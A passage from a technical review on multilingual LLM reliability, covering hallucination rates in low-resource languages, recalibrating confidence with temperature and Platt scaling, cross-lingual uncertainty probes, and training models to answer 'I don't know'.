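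They also suspect tokenization, because Icelandic words split into more tokens. This raises the token-level rate only if wrong words split into more tokens than correct ones, as rare names may. It can also raise the answer-level rate, because each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of tokens at random, a 10-token answer has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm and a 30-token answer has a 26% chance.

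### Passages and vague answers in Armenian and Burmese

Trivedi and colleagues tested the same Armenian questions with and without a supporting paragraph. Their hallucination rate is the share of answers that the classifier labeled as contradictions. Because that classifier was so unreliable, the table also shows the share of answers that human checks found wrong, calculated from the study's counts. Where the counts don't determine the exact share, the table gives a range.

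| Model | With paragraph: classifier | With paragraph: people | Without: classifier | Without: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 18–26% | 32% | 40–46% |
| HyGPT 10B | 24% | 52% | 56% | 64–78% |

When given the paragraph, HyGPT, a model built for Armenian, hallucinated slightly less than Llama by the classifier's count but was wrong at least twice as often by the human count. Removing the paragraph also worsened Llama's answers more than the published rise of 6 points suggests. With 50 questions per model, only the large differences mean much. Gemini 2.5 is left out of the table because the study's counts for it contradict each other. The counts for Llama without the paragraph are off by at least one answer.

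In Burmese, the models answered 99 questions about mpox from memory. SeaLLM, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 5%, compared with 19% for Llama 3.1 8B under the same plain prompt. But 40% to 50% of SeaLLM's answers were very generic. Asked for the symptoms of mpox, it replied that the disease has many, mainly fever and skin problems. The classifier tends to label such an answer neutral, so it counts toward the total but not as an error. Under the outcome counts used for short questions, it would be a failure to answer.

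### Why the studies disagree

The findings of Obaid ul Islam and colleagues seem to contradict those of Thoresen and Smart, but German is the only language that both teams tested. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues covered 30 languages, none of them Danish, Icelandic or English. The team also dropped languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil because GPT-4 wrote them too poorly to produce test data. Leaving out the languages where models are weakest makes a link with resource level harder to find.

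The tasks also differ in what causes errors. In a closed-book test, errors depend on the facts a model has learned, and questions drawn from each language's own Wikipedia may not be equally hard. When the model is given a passage, its errors depend mostly on how well it reads and writes the language. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) reports that models did worse on the same content in several lower-resource languages than in English, which fits the Icelandic result. A gap between languages could therefore be obvious with a passage but hard to see without one. The Armenian results show how much the passage matters within a single language.

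Answer length also affects how to interpret a hallucination rate. If 8% of tokens are hallucinated in both languages, a typical 300-token answer in French contains 24 hallucinated tokens and a typical 120-token answer in Sindhi contains about 10. The French answer also contains many more correct tokens. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the needed information an answer covers. A model that gives short, safe answers in Sindhi could have a low hallucination rate for the same reason as SeaLLM in Burmese.

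The evidence for higher error rates in low-resource languages is stronger for answers based on a passage than for answers from memory, but even the passage-based evidence covers only four languages and relies on a detector whose errors were not corrected for. Neither study is a good source for a Swahili figure. A small test would be more useful, using the kind of questions the product gets and one or two hundred answers that Swahili speakers have checked claim by claim. It should report both wrong and right claims per answer, so that a model can't look accurate just by saying very little.

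## Recalibrating without labelled answers in the target language

Some models rank their answers reasonably well but give confidence scores that are too high. A developer can correct these scores with a formula that does not change the answers or the accuracy. Fitting the formula requires labelled data (questions with known answers), and developers often have none in a language such as Swahili. They can instead use labelled data from English, pool it from several other languages, or translate questions that already have answers.

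### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number before converting the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit of option k, the sum runs over all the options, and T is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher values bring the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence, and values between 0 and 1 raise it.

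To fit the temperature T, the developer runs the model on labelled questions, stores the logits, and searches for the T with the lowest average loss. The loss for one question is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right answer after scaling by T. This loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1, so confident errors add the most to the average. The search takes very little compute because it reuses the stored logits.

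For a single score, such as P(True) or a stated probability, the same method works on the log-odds. A confidence of c has log-odds x = ln(c / (1 − c)), and the scaled confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−x / T)). A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the developer has to cap the scores first, for example at 99%.

In the worked example, 60% of the Swahili answers given with 0.9 confidence are right. The log-odds are 2.20 for 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6, so the temperature that lowers 0.9 to 0.6 is 2.20 / 0.41, or about 5.4. The temperature for English is 1, because 90% of the English answers given with 0.9 confidence are right.

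### When the scores also need a shift

The Swahili answers given with 0.6 confidence are right only 40% of the time, and no positive temperature can lower their confidence to 0.4. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by the temperature, so positive log-odds stay positive and the confidence can approach 0.5 but never fall below it. At a temperature of 5.4, 0.6 becomes 0.52.

Platt scaling adds a shift by replacing x / T with a × x + b, and fits a and b with the same loss. For the Swahili answers, a = 0.45 and b = −0.59 turn a confidence of 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.6 into 0.4.

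| Correction in Swahili | 0.9 becomes | 0.6 becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Temperature of 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Temperature fitted to all 100 answers (6.9) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Platt scaling | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

Even with perfect calibration, the Brier score is barely better than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. A system that answers only when its confidence is at least 0.8 would now correctly decline every Swahili question, because neither group of answers is right 80% of the time.

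Whether a shift is needed depends on the type of score. In a four-option question, a high temperature moves confidence towards 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other three options, a temperature of about 2.2 turns 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.6 into 0.4. Temperature scaling alone may therefore be enough for multiple-choice questions but not for P(True) or stated probabilities.

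### Why rescaling does not improve ranking

Dividing log-odds by a positive temperature or applying Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change which of two answers has the higher score, so AUROC within a language stays the same. With multiple-choice questions, the order can shift slightly because the new score also depends on how the model spread its probability over the other options.

Platt scaling can raise the AUROC of answers pooled from two languages without changing it within either language. In the worked example, the pooled AUROC for English and Swahili rises from 0.65 to 0.72 after scaling because Swahili answers with a confidence of 0.9 no longer rank level with English answers at 0.9. The AUROC stays at 0.71 for English and 0.60 for Swahili. A study that reports only a pooled AUROC can therefore make a rescaling method look as if it improved ranking within each language.

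*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) compared recalibrating probes with training them on multilingual data. The probes were first trained on English mathematics problems to predict whether a model would solve a problem, then applied in nine other languages. Platt scaling fitted on labelled problems in all ten languages lowered the average ECE over eight model configurations from 0.13 to 0.08 but left the average AUROC at 0.68. Training the probes on the same number of problems spread over the ten languages gave an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.73. When ranking is poor, labels are therefore more useful for training a new score than for rescaling the old one.

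### Using English labels

The main early study of recalibration across languages is *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022). It tested mBERT and XLM-R, which classify text rather than write it. The researchers trained both models on English examples of each task, then measured their calibration in other languages. The tasks included XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and XCOPA, which asks which of two sentences is the cause or effect of a third.

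The table shows average ECE over the non-English languages. Label smoothing, which also helped the instruction-tuned models described earlier, was used here in the English training. "Extra training" means further training on examples in the target language.

| Correction | Target-language labels | XLM-R, XNLI | mBERT, XNLI | XLM-R, XCOPA | mBERT, XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.133 | 0.123 | 0.201 | 0.235 |
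| English temperature | No | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| English temperature and label smoothing | No | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| Target-language temperature | Yes | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.160 | 0.201 |
| Target-language temperature and label smoothing | Yes | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.069 |
| Extra training and label smoothing | Yes | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.035 |

On XNLI, a temperature fitted only on English data halved the expected calibration error (ECE). Fitting it on up to 2,500 labelled examples in each target language lowered ECE by only another 0.013 to 0.015, and about 500 examples gave most of that benefit.

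The XCOPA results for temperature scaling alone probably reflect a failed search for the best temperature. With two options, a high enough temperature brings every confidence close to 0.5, and mBERT was right 54.5% of the time, so its ECE could have fallen to roughly 0.05. The search started at a temperature of 1.5 and probably stopped too early. The same problem may explain why mBERT's highest XNLI error across languages fell only from 0.45, in Thai, to 0.30 after fitting on target-language labels. Developers can avoid this by calculating the loss over a wide range of temperatures, such as 0.2 to 50, and checking that the chosen temperature gives the lowest loss.

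Extra training can also change accuracy. With 2,500 examples per language, XLM-R's accuracy on XNLI rose from 74.9% to 79.4%, but with 100 examples its accuracy on XCOPA fell from 74.3% to 67.2%. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend extra training only when there is enough data, and otherwise a target-language temperature with label smoothing.

A temperature fitted on English corrects only the error the model makes in English. In the worked example that error is zero, so the English temperature is 1 and the Swahili ECE stays at 0.25. The classifiers in the 2022 study were overconfident in English too, with an ECE of 0.07 for XLM-R on XNLI, so the English temperature had an error to correct.

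### Pooling labels from several languages

In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) compared English labels with a multilingual pool. They trained five models on English questions about passages that contain the answer, then tested them on the same questions in 12 languages.

Some of these models generate answers, so there is no fixed list of options to rescale. Yang and colleagues took up to 20 likely answers to each question, divided each answer's probability by the total for the list, and applied the temperature to the logarithms of the results. For example, if a model gives "2004" a probability of 0.6, "2006" 0.3 and "2005" 0.1, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "2004" to 0.47. Questions whose right answer is missing from the list are hard to use in fitting, but leaving them out would make the model look too accurate, especially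 in languages where it is weak. Fitting on whether the top answer was right or wrong is safer.

They fitted one temperature on 10,600 English questions and another on 3,000 questions in seven languages. The table gives the ECE for two of the models.

| Model | Labels used | Average over 12 languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | None | 0.164 | 0.068 |
| mBERT | English | 0.063 | 0.067 |
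| mBERT | Seven languages | 0.059 | 0.079 |
| mBART | None | 0.226 | 0.092 |
| mBART | English | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| mBART | Seven languages | 0.102 | 0.030 |

The multilingual set was much better for mBART, which generates its answers, but hardly better for mBERT, which selects them from the passage. It also lowered the error in languages it did not include, such as Swahili and Korean. The journal version, *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2026), also concludes that a small set of translated multilingual examples improves calibration.

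A pooled temperature may improve calibration in some languages and worsen it in others. In the worked example, the best single temperature for the English and Swahili answers together is about 2. It lowers the Swahili ECE from 0.25 to 0.15 but raises the English ECE from 0 to 0.11. A pooled temperature also made mBERT's English calibration slightly worse.

Pooling works poorly if the languages need opposite corrections. *Beyond the Final Layer* fitted a single temperature for 15 languages together. This helped Aya, which was overconfident in all of them, but did almost nothing for Llama, which was very underconfident in Japanese and slightly overconfident in Yoruba. To fit a temperature for Swahili, it therefore seems better to pool languages in which the model's accuracy is similar than to include every language with labels. Ahuja and colleagues indirectly support this, as they found that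 languages with less training text, or with grammar less like English, usually had larger calibration errors.

### Translating labelled questions

Translating an English question set also provides labels, because the set comes with its answers. For short answers, the developer only has to add the names, spellings and number formats that speakers of the target language use.

Language models can translate labelled questions into the target language, but the translated questions may be too easy. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* tested 25 models on the same items translated by people and by a language model. Overconfidence was lower on the language model's translation in 18 of the 23 combinations of test and language. On XNLI, confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 3.6 points with human translations and 1.4 points with machine ones. A temperature fitted on the machine translations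 would be too low for text that people write. Mistranslations tend to make a model look overconfident, which pushes the fitted temperature too high. The two errors may partly cancel out, but not reliably.

In Kale's Marathi study, calibration errors were also much larger on local questions than on translated trivia, so a temperature fitted on translated questions could leave much of the error on local ones uncorrected.

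Developers who can train the model can instead use translated data. Yang and colleagues trained models on 9,929 English questions and then on the same questions plus translations into five languages, or on an equally large set of English questions. The table gives the average ECE.

| Training data | mBERT | XLM-R | mT5 | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,929 English questions | 0.178 | 0.133 | 0.241 | 0.330 |
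| 59,574 English questions | 0.122 | 0.118 | 0.233 | 0.358 |
| The 9,929 questions in six languages | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.224 | 0.324 |

Translated data greatly improved the calibration of mBERT and XLM-R, which answer by selecting a span of the passage. It helped these models more than using six times as much English data. It hardly helped mT5 and mBART, which generate their answers, as current assistants do.

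### How far the older results apply to current models

Most of the models in the studies by Ahuja and Yang are small by today's standards, and the researchers trained them on English examples of the test task. Current assistants are trained much more broadly, so a temperature fitted on English data may not correct the same kind of error in them. The tasks in these studies also supplied the text needed to answer, whereas a question about Maathai's prize tests recall. A model can be overconfident about a fact it never learned even if it handles the language well.

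Yang and colleagues included one modern model, Llama 2, but calibrated it with examples in the prompt instead of a temperature. Adding the two most similar solved questions in the target language lowered the chat version's ECE in Swahili from 0.46 to 0.28 and raised its accuracy from 7% to 45%. ECE also fell in Finnish, Indonesian and Korean but rose from 0.12 to 0.24 in Russian and from 0.11 to 0.16 in English. The method still needs a collection of labelled questions to choose from.

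Evidence from newer models favours target-language labels. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, a temperature fitted in English overcorrected, leaving the models underconfident in other languages on average, and it nearly tripled the ECE of two of them. Temperatures fitted in each language did better, but only with enough labels. The average ECE was 0.041 both without correction and with 50 labels, and it fell to 0.032 with 200 labels and 0.029 with 500.

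*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 examples were enough for large improvements on mathematics questions. The two results are compatible if the scores in that study were further off initially. A rough estimate of the temperature can easily reduce a large error, but when scores are nearly right, the noise from 50 labels can cancel the gain. Both studies used tasks with fixed options or numerical answers, so neither tests recall of facts in a low-resource language.

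### Which labels to use first

No study described here compares all the sources of labels on a current model, so this order is partly a matter of judgment.

| Labels available | Suggested correction |
|---|---|
| 200 or more answers in the target language | Fit a temperature, or Platt scaling for true/false and stated scores |
| 50 to 200 answers in the target language | Fit a temperature only if confidence and accuracy differ by more than about 10 points |
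| Human-translated questions | Fit on these, and check on local questions |
| Labels in other languages | Pool languages where the model has similar accuracy |
| Questions translated by a language model | Fit on these after a speaker has checked a sample, and expect some remaining overconfidence |
| English labels only | Use the English temperature only if a small test in the target language supports it |

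The 10-point limit comes from sampling error. With 100 answers, half of them right, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of 5 points, so a difference below 10 points could easily be chance. LACE, which chooses layers for each language, needs more labels than are available in most of these cases.

When a task has no labels, *Thermometer* (2024) predicts its temperature with a small model trained on several labelled tasks. The small model takes as input the main model's internal activations on the new task's unlabelled questions. The method transferred between datasets, benchmarks and models of different sizes in the same family. A developer could treat each language as a task, but would first have to test whether the predictions also transfer between languages.

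### Checking that the correction helped

A correction that lowers ECE in one language can raise it in another, so developers need at least a few labels in each language to check the correction, even if they fit the temperature on other languages. About 100 answers graded by Swahili speakers would easily reveal a 25-point gap like the one in the worked example, but these answers must not also be used for fitting.

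The signed gap shows whether the correction went too far. If mean confidence was 10 points above accuracy before scaling and is 10 points below it afterwards, the ECE may be the same, but the system will now withhold correct answers. Applying the Swahili temperature of 5.4 to the English answers in the worked example would lower their mean confidence from 78% to 57%, although 78% of them are right.

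The Brier score is a good second check because it does not depend on bins. A rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can only change the Brier score through calibration, so a rise on new questions means the correction made calibration worse. With 100 answers, the developer should calculate the change for each answer and check that the average change is at least two standard errors from zero. ECE and the Brier score can disagree when the change is small. In one of the eight configurations that Paganelli and colleagues tested, Platt scaling raised ECE from 0.133 to 0.141 but lowered the Brier score from 0.193 to 0.190.

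A very high fitted temperature, or a Platt slope near zero, gives almost every answer the same confidence, which means that the original scores do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A negative slope means that higher scores went with more errors in the labelled data, either by chance or because of faulty grading. In these cases, the developer should check the grading and then try another way of obtaining confidence.

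## Reading uncertainty from internal activations across languages

Rescaling cannot help when a model's scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer who can run the model on their own hardware can instead train a probe, a small classifier that turns the model's activations (the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text) into a new confidence score. Training a probe takes questions with known answers, which are easy to find in English but hard to find in Swahili, so it matters whether a probe trained on a model's English answers also works on its Swahili ones.

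### Training a probe

After each of its 32 layers, Llama-3.1-8B holds a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. To train a probe, the developer asks the model a few thousand questions, grades each answer as right or wrong, and saves the list from one layer and one token per question. The last token of the question reflects the model's state before it writes anything, while the last token of the answer also reflects what it wrote. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a confidence score:

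confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

In this formula, h is the saved list, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to bring the score close to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. With 4,096 weights and perhaps 2,000 questions, a probe can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new questions. Developers therefore penalise large weights and test on questions left out of training.

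Suppose h has only two numbers, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and b is −0.3. An English question with h = (2, −1) has a total of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.69. Now suppose that asking any question in Swahili adds 0.5 to the first number and subtracts 3 from the second. Every Swahili total is then 1.1 too low, and this question's confidence falls from 0.69 to 0.43. The Swahili answers keep their order, so AUROC stays the same, but the probe is now underconfident. The ranking gets worse only if the numbers that predict right answers in English do not predict them in Swahili, and adding a constant to the totals cannot fix that.

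### Probes that read a mix of layers

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov trained a linear probe on one language and tested it on others. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on up to 5,237 short questions from MKQA and 4,215 from Global-MMLU, asked without the answer options. The probe reads a weighted average of all the layers, with weights learned during training. They trained it on French in the main experiments, and also on English. The table compares the English-trained probe, reading the last answer token on MKQA, with a probe trained in the test language. The own-language figures are calculated from the published differences.

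| Question language | Llama: AUROC | Llama: own-language AUROC | Llama: ECE | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: own-language AUROC | Qwen: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| French | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Spanish | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Polish | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Russian | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
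| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

Ranking transferred fairly well, with a loss of 4 to 9 points of AUROC except for Llama in Japanese, but calibration transferred badly. Llama answered only 14% of the Japanese questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.68 means the probe was very confident in most answers, with an average confidence of perhaps 0.8.

Kyriakou and colleagues compared all pairs of languages and found that ranking gets worse as the languages become less related, while calibration depends more on how similar the model's accuracy is in the two languages. A probe trained in a language where the model is often right will also predict high accuracy in other languages. But Llama's accuracy in English was 38%, so this effect accounts for only about 24 points of the Japanese error. The rest probably comes from a shift in the activations, like the one in the two-number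 example. On Global-MMLU, the English-trained probes had smaller errors, with an ECE between 0.11 and 0.27 in the other languages.

### Comparison with scores that need no training

The researchers also compared a French-trained probe with three other confidence scores for Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives AUROC and then ECE on MKQA.

| Score | Spanish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on French | 0.82, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.16 | 0.64, 0.16 |
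| Sequence likelihood | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.79, 0.62 | 0.81, 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.30, 0.19 | 0.43, 0.12 | 0.60, 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.72, 0.61 | 0.67, 0.72 |

Sequence likelihood, here the length-corrected probability of the answer, ranked answers as well as the probe did in Spanish and Russian and much better in Japanese. The probe's advantage was its lower ECE, but the comparison favours it because it used thousands of French labels and the other scores used none. Fitting Platt scaling to sequence likelihood on the same labels would probably have removed much of its calibration error.

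The low ECE of P(True) is misleading. In each language, the ECE is within one percentage point of the model's accuracy (18%, 13% and 12%), as it would be if P(True) were nearly zero for every answer. The researchers used the probability of the "true" token alone, not its share of the combined probability of "true" and "false", so any probability that went to other tokens lowered the score.

The probe's probabilities are not ready to use either. In Japanese its Brier score was 0.16, while giving every answer a confidence of 0.12, the model's accuracy in that language, would have scored a better 0.11. On MKQA, the French-trained probe did worse than this kind of constant guess in all five other languages. Making the guess requires measuring the model's accuracy, but about 100 graded answers are enough.

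Reading the last question token instead gave worse ranking but usually better calibration. In Spanish, for example, AUROC was 0.71 and ECE was 0.14. Some of the Japanese shortfall may also come from grading. GPT-4.1, which graded the answers, agreed with native speakers on 90% of them overall, but it agreed less often in Japanese, where it mostly erred by rejecting correct answers.

### Aligning the languages without labels

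Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, trained a separate linear probe at every layer of several Qwen2.5 and Llama models. One of their question sets covers eight languages, including Khmer and Lao, and pairs sound questions, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?", with ones that rest on a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" Each probe predicts whether a question is sound from the model's activations at the question's last token.

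Probes transferred between languages worst in the early layers, best in the middle and upper-middle layers, and less well again near the end. At the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, an English-trained probe was right on 89% of English questions and 79% of Khmer questions. Probes trained on low-resource languages such as Khmer lost less accuracy when applied to other languages.

Two methods narrowed the gap without further labels. Mean shifting subtracts the average Khmer activation from the average English one and adds the difference to every Khmer activation before it goes to the probe. This removed much of the gap. Linear projection uses translated question pairs to fit a matrix that maps each Khmer activation as closely as possible onto its English counterpart, and it nearly closed the gap. After projection, the best probe for Khmer in Qwen2.5-14B was trained on Malay and reached 88% accuracy,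 more than the probe trained on Khmer itself.

For a linear probe, mean shifting adds the same constant to every score in the target language, so it cannot change the ranking of the answers. Since it still improved accuracy, part of the English-to-Khmer loss came from a misplaced cut-off, and the ranking had transferred better than the accuracy figures suggest. Projection can change the ranking, but it requires parallel questions.

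Mean shifting is riskier when the probe predicts whether the model's answer is right. Xiao and colleagues' sets have the same share of false premises in every language, so the average activations differ mainly because of the language. If a model gets 60% right in English and 30% in Swahili, some of the difference between the averages probably reflects the missing knowledge. Mean shifting removes that part too, so the probe will predict that about 60% of the Swahili answers are right.

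Fine-tuning a model to translate questions, without giving it any answers, also improved the probes' accuracy. After training on Khmer and English pairs, average accuracy at the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B rose by about 2 points to 88%. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on Khmer and Thai or on Lao and English improved results in the upper layers by more than 10 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the layers where the model prepares its output became better aligned across languages.

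### Labels that do not depend on what the model knows

Xiao and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about confidence in the model's own answers. Whether a premise is false does not depend on the language of the question, so a probe could detect a false premise in Khmer without detecting whether the model can answer sound questions in Khmer. For example, the probe might detect that a question wrongly assumes Wangari Maathai won a physics prize, while the model still gives the wrong year for her peace prize.

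In one test, warning Qwen2.5-7B that a question might rest on a false premise raised its score on such questions from 20% to 44% in Vietnamese, but only from 0.7% to 2% in Lao. A probe could trigger such a warning automatically. The researchers gave the warning only on false-premise questions, so they did not measure how often it leads a model to challenge a true premise.

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, report that a more elaborate detector, which follows activations through all the layers, transfers successfully to French, Bangla and Amharic. It classifies answers supplied by a dataset, not the model's own. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate English questions and answers and kept the English labels, so an answer labeled false in English is also labeled false in Amharic, regardless of what the model knows. In one of the two datasets, the right answers are reference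 answers and the wrong ones come from a small language model. A detector could partly separate them by style, which may have contributed to its AUROC of up to 0.99 in English.

### Detectors that fail when trained only in English

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* also tested detectors that read activations, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of three kinds of fact, Datta and colleagues generated about 2,500 questions per language, such as "What is the capital of Irion County?", and they added multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU. Their detectors use activations from the final layer at the first token of the answer. The table gives the AUROC on capitals for detectors that read the attention part of that layer, averaged over the four models. The English-only row is calculated from published percentage changes.

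| Detector trained on | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| The language tested | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All five languages | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

An English-trained detector was therefore nearly useless in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Training on all five languages recovered nearly all of the lost performance, although these figures may be slightly too high. The researchers split the combined data at random, so the German version of a Hindi test question may have been in the training set.

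Their main finding is that the performance of detectors trained in the right language falls much less than the models' accuracy. On capitals, accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu, while the AUROC of a similar detector fell from 0.79 to about 0.70. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The detector's margin above chance fell from 0.29 to about 0.20, a loss of almost a third, while accuracy fell by two thirds.

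Grading also affects these results. The researchers counted an answer as right if it contained the reference. For questions about capitals, this rule disagreed with a human reader in about 20% of non-English cases, mostly because of spelling variants. A detector trained in Hindi, unlike one trained in English, can learn which names the rule tends to reject. That would give same-language training an advantage unrelated to uncertainty.

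### Predicting success before the answer

Paganelli and colleagues found a similar but smaller loss with their mathematics probes. Each model attempted 3,000 problems five times in each of ten languages, and the probes learned to predict the share of correct attempts from activations at the last token of the prompt. The ten versions of each problem were kept together in either the training or the test data. The table averages results over eight model configurations and the nine non-English languages, for probes that read the activations of the model being judged.

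| Probe trained on | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 English problems | 0.70 | 0.095 |
| 210 problems in each of ten languages | 0.72 | 0.038 |
| 2,100 problems in the language tested | 0.75 | 0.032 |

English-only training lowered AUROC by 5 points but roughly tripled the ECE. One reason is that success rates differ widely between languages. Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the problems in English and 15% in Swahili.

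Inaccurate probabilities cause practical problems even when the ranking is good. The researchers used probes to send each problem to whichever of the eight configurations offered the best trade-off between predicted success and cost. Always using the strongest configuration solved 86% of the problems. With English-trained probes, the system solved 81%, and Platt scaling on labels from all ten languages raised this to 85%. With the pooled probes, it solved 87% at 13% lower cost than the strongest configuration.

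Predicting success before generation seems harder for models that reason at length. For gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, the AUROC was 0.60 when the probe was trained on English and 0.69 when it was trained on the test language, both the lowest of the eight configurations. The probe uses the model's state before it generates thousands of reasoning tokens, which may change the answer.

### Why the results differ

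Training only on English lowers performance in every study that labels the model's own answers, but estimates of the loss vary. On MKQA, Kyriakou and colleagues' English-trained probes scored about 7 points of AUROC lower on Qwen3-8B than probes trained in the test language. The loss was 5 points for Paganelli and colleagues' probes and about 15 for Datta and colleagues' detectors on capitals.

The age of the models cannot explain this, since both Datta and colleagues' study and *Shared Doubt* include Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of languages does not explain it well either. German is much closer to English than Russian or Japanese is, yet the English-trained detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.62 in German. Lower accuracy is also an unlikely cause. The models' accuracy on capitals fell only from 77% to about 64% in German, and a change in accuracy can ruin calibration but doesn't by itself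 affect AUROC.

The choice of layer is a more likely explanation. Datta and colleagues used the final layer because earlier work had found no gain from other layers, but a layer that works well within one language may still transfer badly to others. In *Shared Doubt*, removing middle layers from the probe made it worse, and removing late layers sometimes improved its results in unseen languages. Xiao and colleagues also found that transfer declines in the last layers, as did *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* for question difficulty.

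The token the model is about to write probably matters too. Before a Hindi city name, the final layer is preparing the first piece of a word in Devanagari script, which is very different from the start of an English answer. Replies to the multiple-choice questions begin with A, B, C or D in every language, and on these questions English-only training lowered the AUROC much less than it did on capitals. On science questions in Bengali, the AUROC was 0.62 with English-only training and 0.64 with training in all the languages, compared with 0.56 and 0.71 on capitals. The gap in Hindi was larger, at 0.62 against 0.70, but still smaller than on capitals.

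Two other differences may have contributed. Datta and colleagues' classifier has a hidden layer of 256 units, or about a million weights for an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 2,000 training questions per kind of fact, so it can memorise features of English far more easily than a linear probe can. The questions also follow a single template, so an English detector could rely on a cue such as the word "County", which looks different in Urdu. Training a linear probe on a middle layer with the same capital-city questions would show how much of the loss comes from these choices.

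### Working from English labels

None of these studies tested a probe on factual questions in Swahili. The only Swahili results are for mathematics, so a developer with English labels has to test whether a probe trained on them transfers.

A sensible starting point is a linear probe with a strong penalty on its weights, trained on the middle layers or an average of all layers. In *Shared Doubt*, an equal-weight average did about as well as learned layer weights, and it leaves less to tune. Choosing the layer by its results on English questions may favour late layers that do not transfer. It is better to choose the layer where an English-trained probe ranks answers best in some other languages, such as Hindi and Indonesian, using translated questions with an answer key.

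Those labels can also be used for training. But the pooled labels that helped Paganelli and colleagues covered every language they tested, as did Datta and colleagues' labels, so neither result proves that Hindi and Indonesian labels help in Swahili. Training the probe on all languages but one and testing it on the remaining one, for each language in turn, gives an estimate of how well labels transfer to a new language. All versions of a question must stay on the same side of the split, or the probe may score well by recognising the fact.

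Unlabelled Swahili questions allow mean shifting, and parallel ones allow projection, but the developer should still expect the average confidence to be wrong afterwards.

The check on real Swahili answers is essential. If speakers grade 200 answers and accept 30, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05. That is precise enough to show that the probe beats chance, but not that it beats a rival score by 0.03. The comparison should include the product of the token probabilities, which takes almost no extra computation and matched the probe in several languages. If the two perform about equally, the probe is not worth maintaining, because a developer has to retrain it whenever the model changes.

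The same 200 answers can be used to correct the confidence level. Suppose the probe's average confidence is 0.45 and the model is right 15% of the time. Lowering b by about 1.5 brings the average close to 0.15 and turns a confidence of 0.69 into 0.33. Since b is the only number being fitted, 200 labels are enough, with some further answers set aside for testing. The graded questions should include some from local Swahili sources, because a probe trained on English trivia could fail on questions about Kenyan news. The models that Yax and colleagues trained had a similar problem with new subjects.

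## Training a model in English to say it does not know

A probe doesn't change the model's replies, so a separate program has to decide which ones to withhold. Developers can instead fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) to reply "I don't know" itself. Nearly all the published work on this uses English questions, so a developer with Swahili-speaking users needs to find out how much of the new behaviour carries over to Swahili.

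### The usual recipe

The developer starts with questions that have an answer key, asks the model each one several times and grades the replies. If the model usually gets a question right, the developer adds it to the training set with one of the model's own correct answers. Otherwise, the developer adds it with "I don't know" as the answer. This teaches the model when to answer without teaching it new facts.

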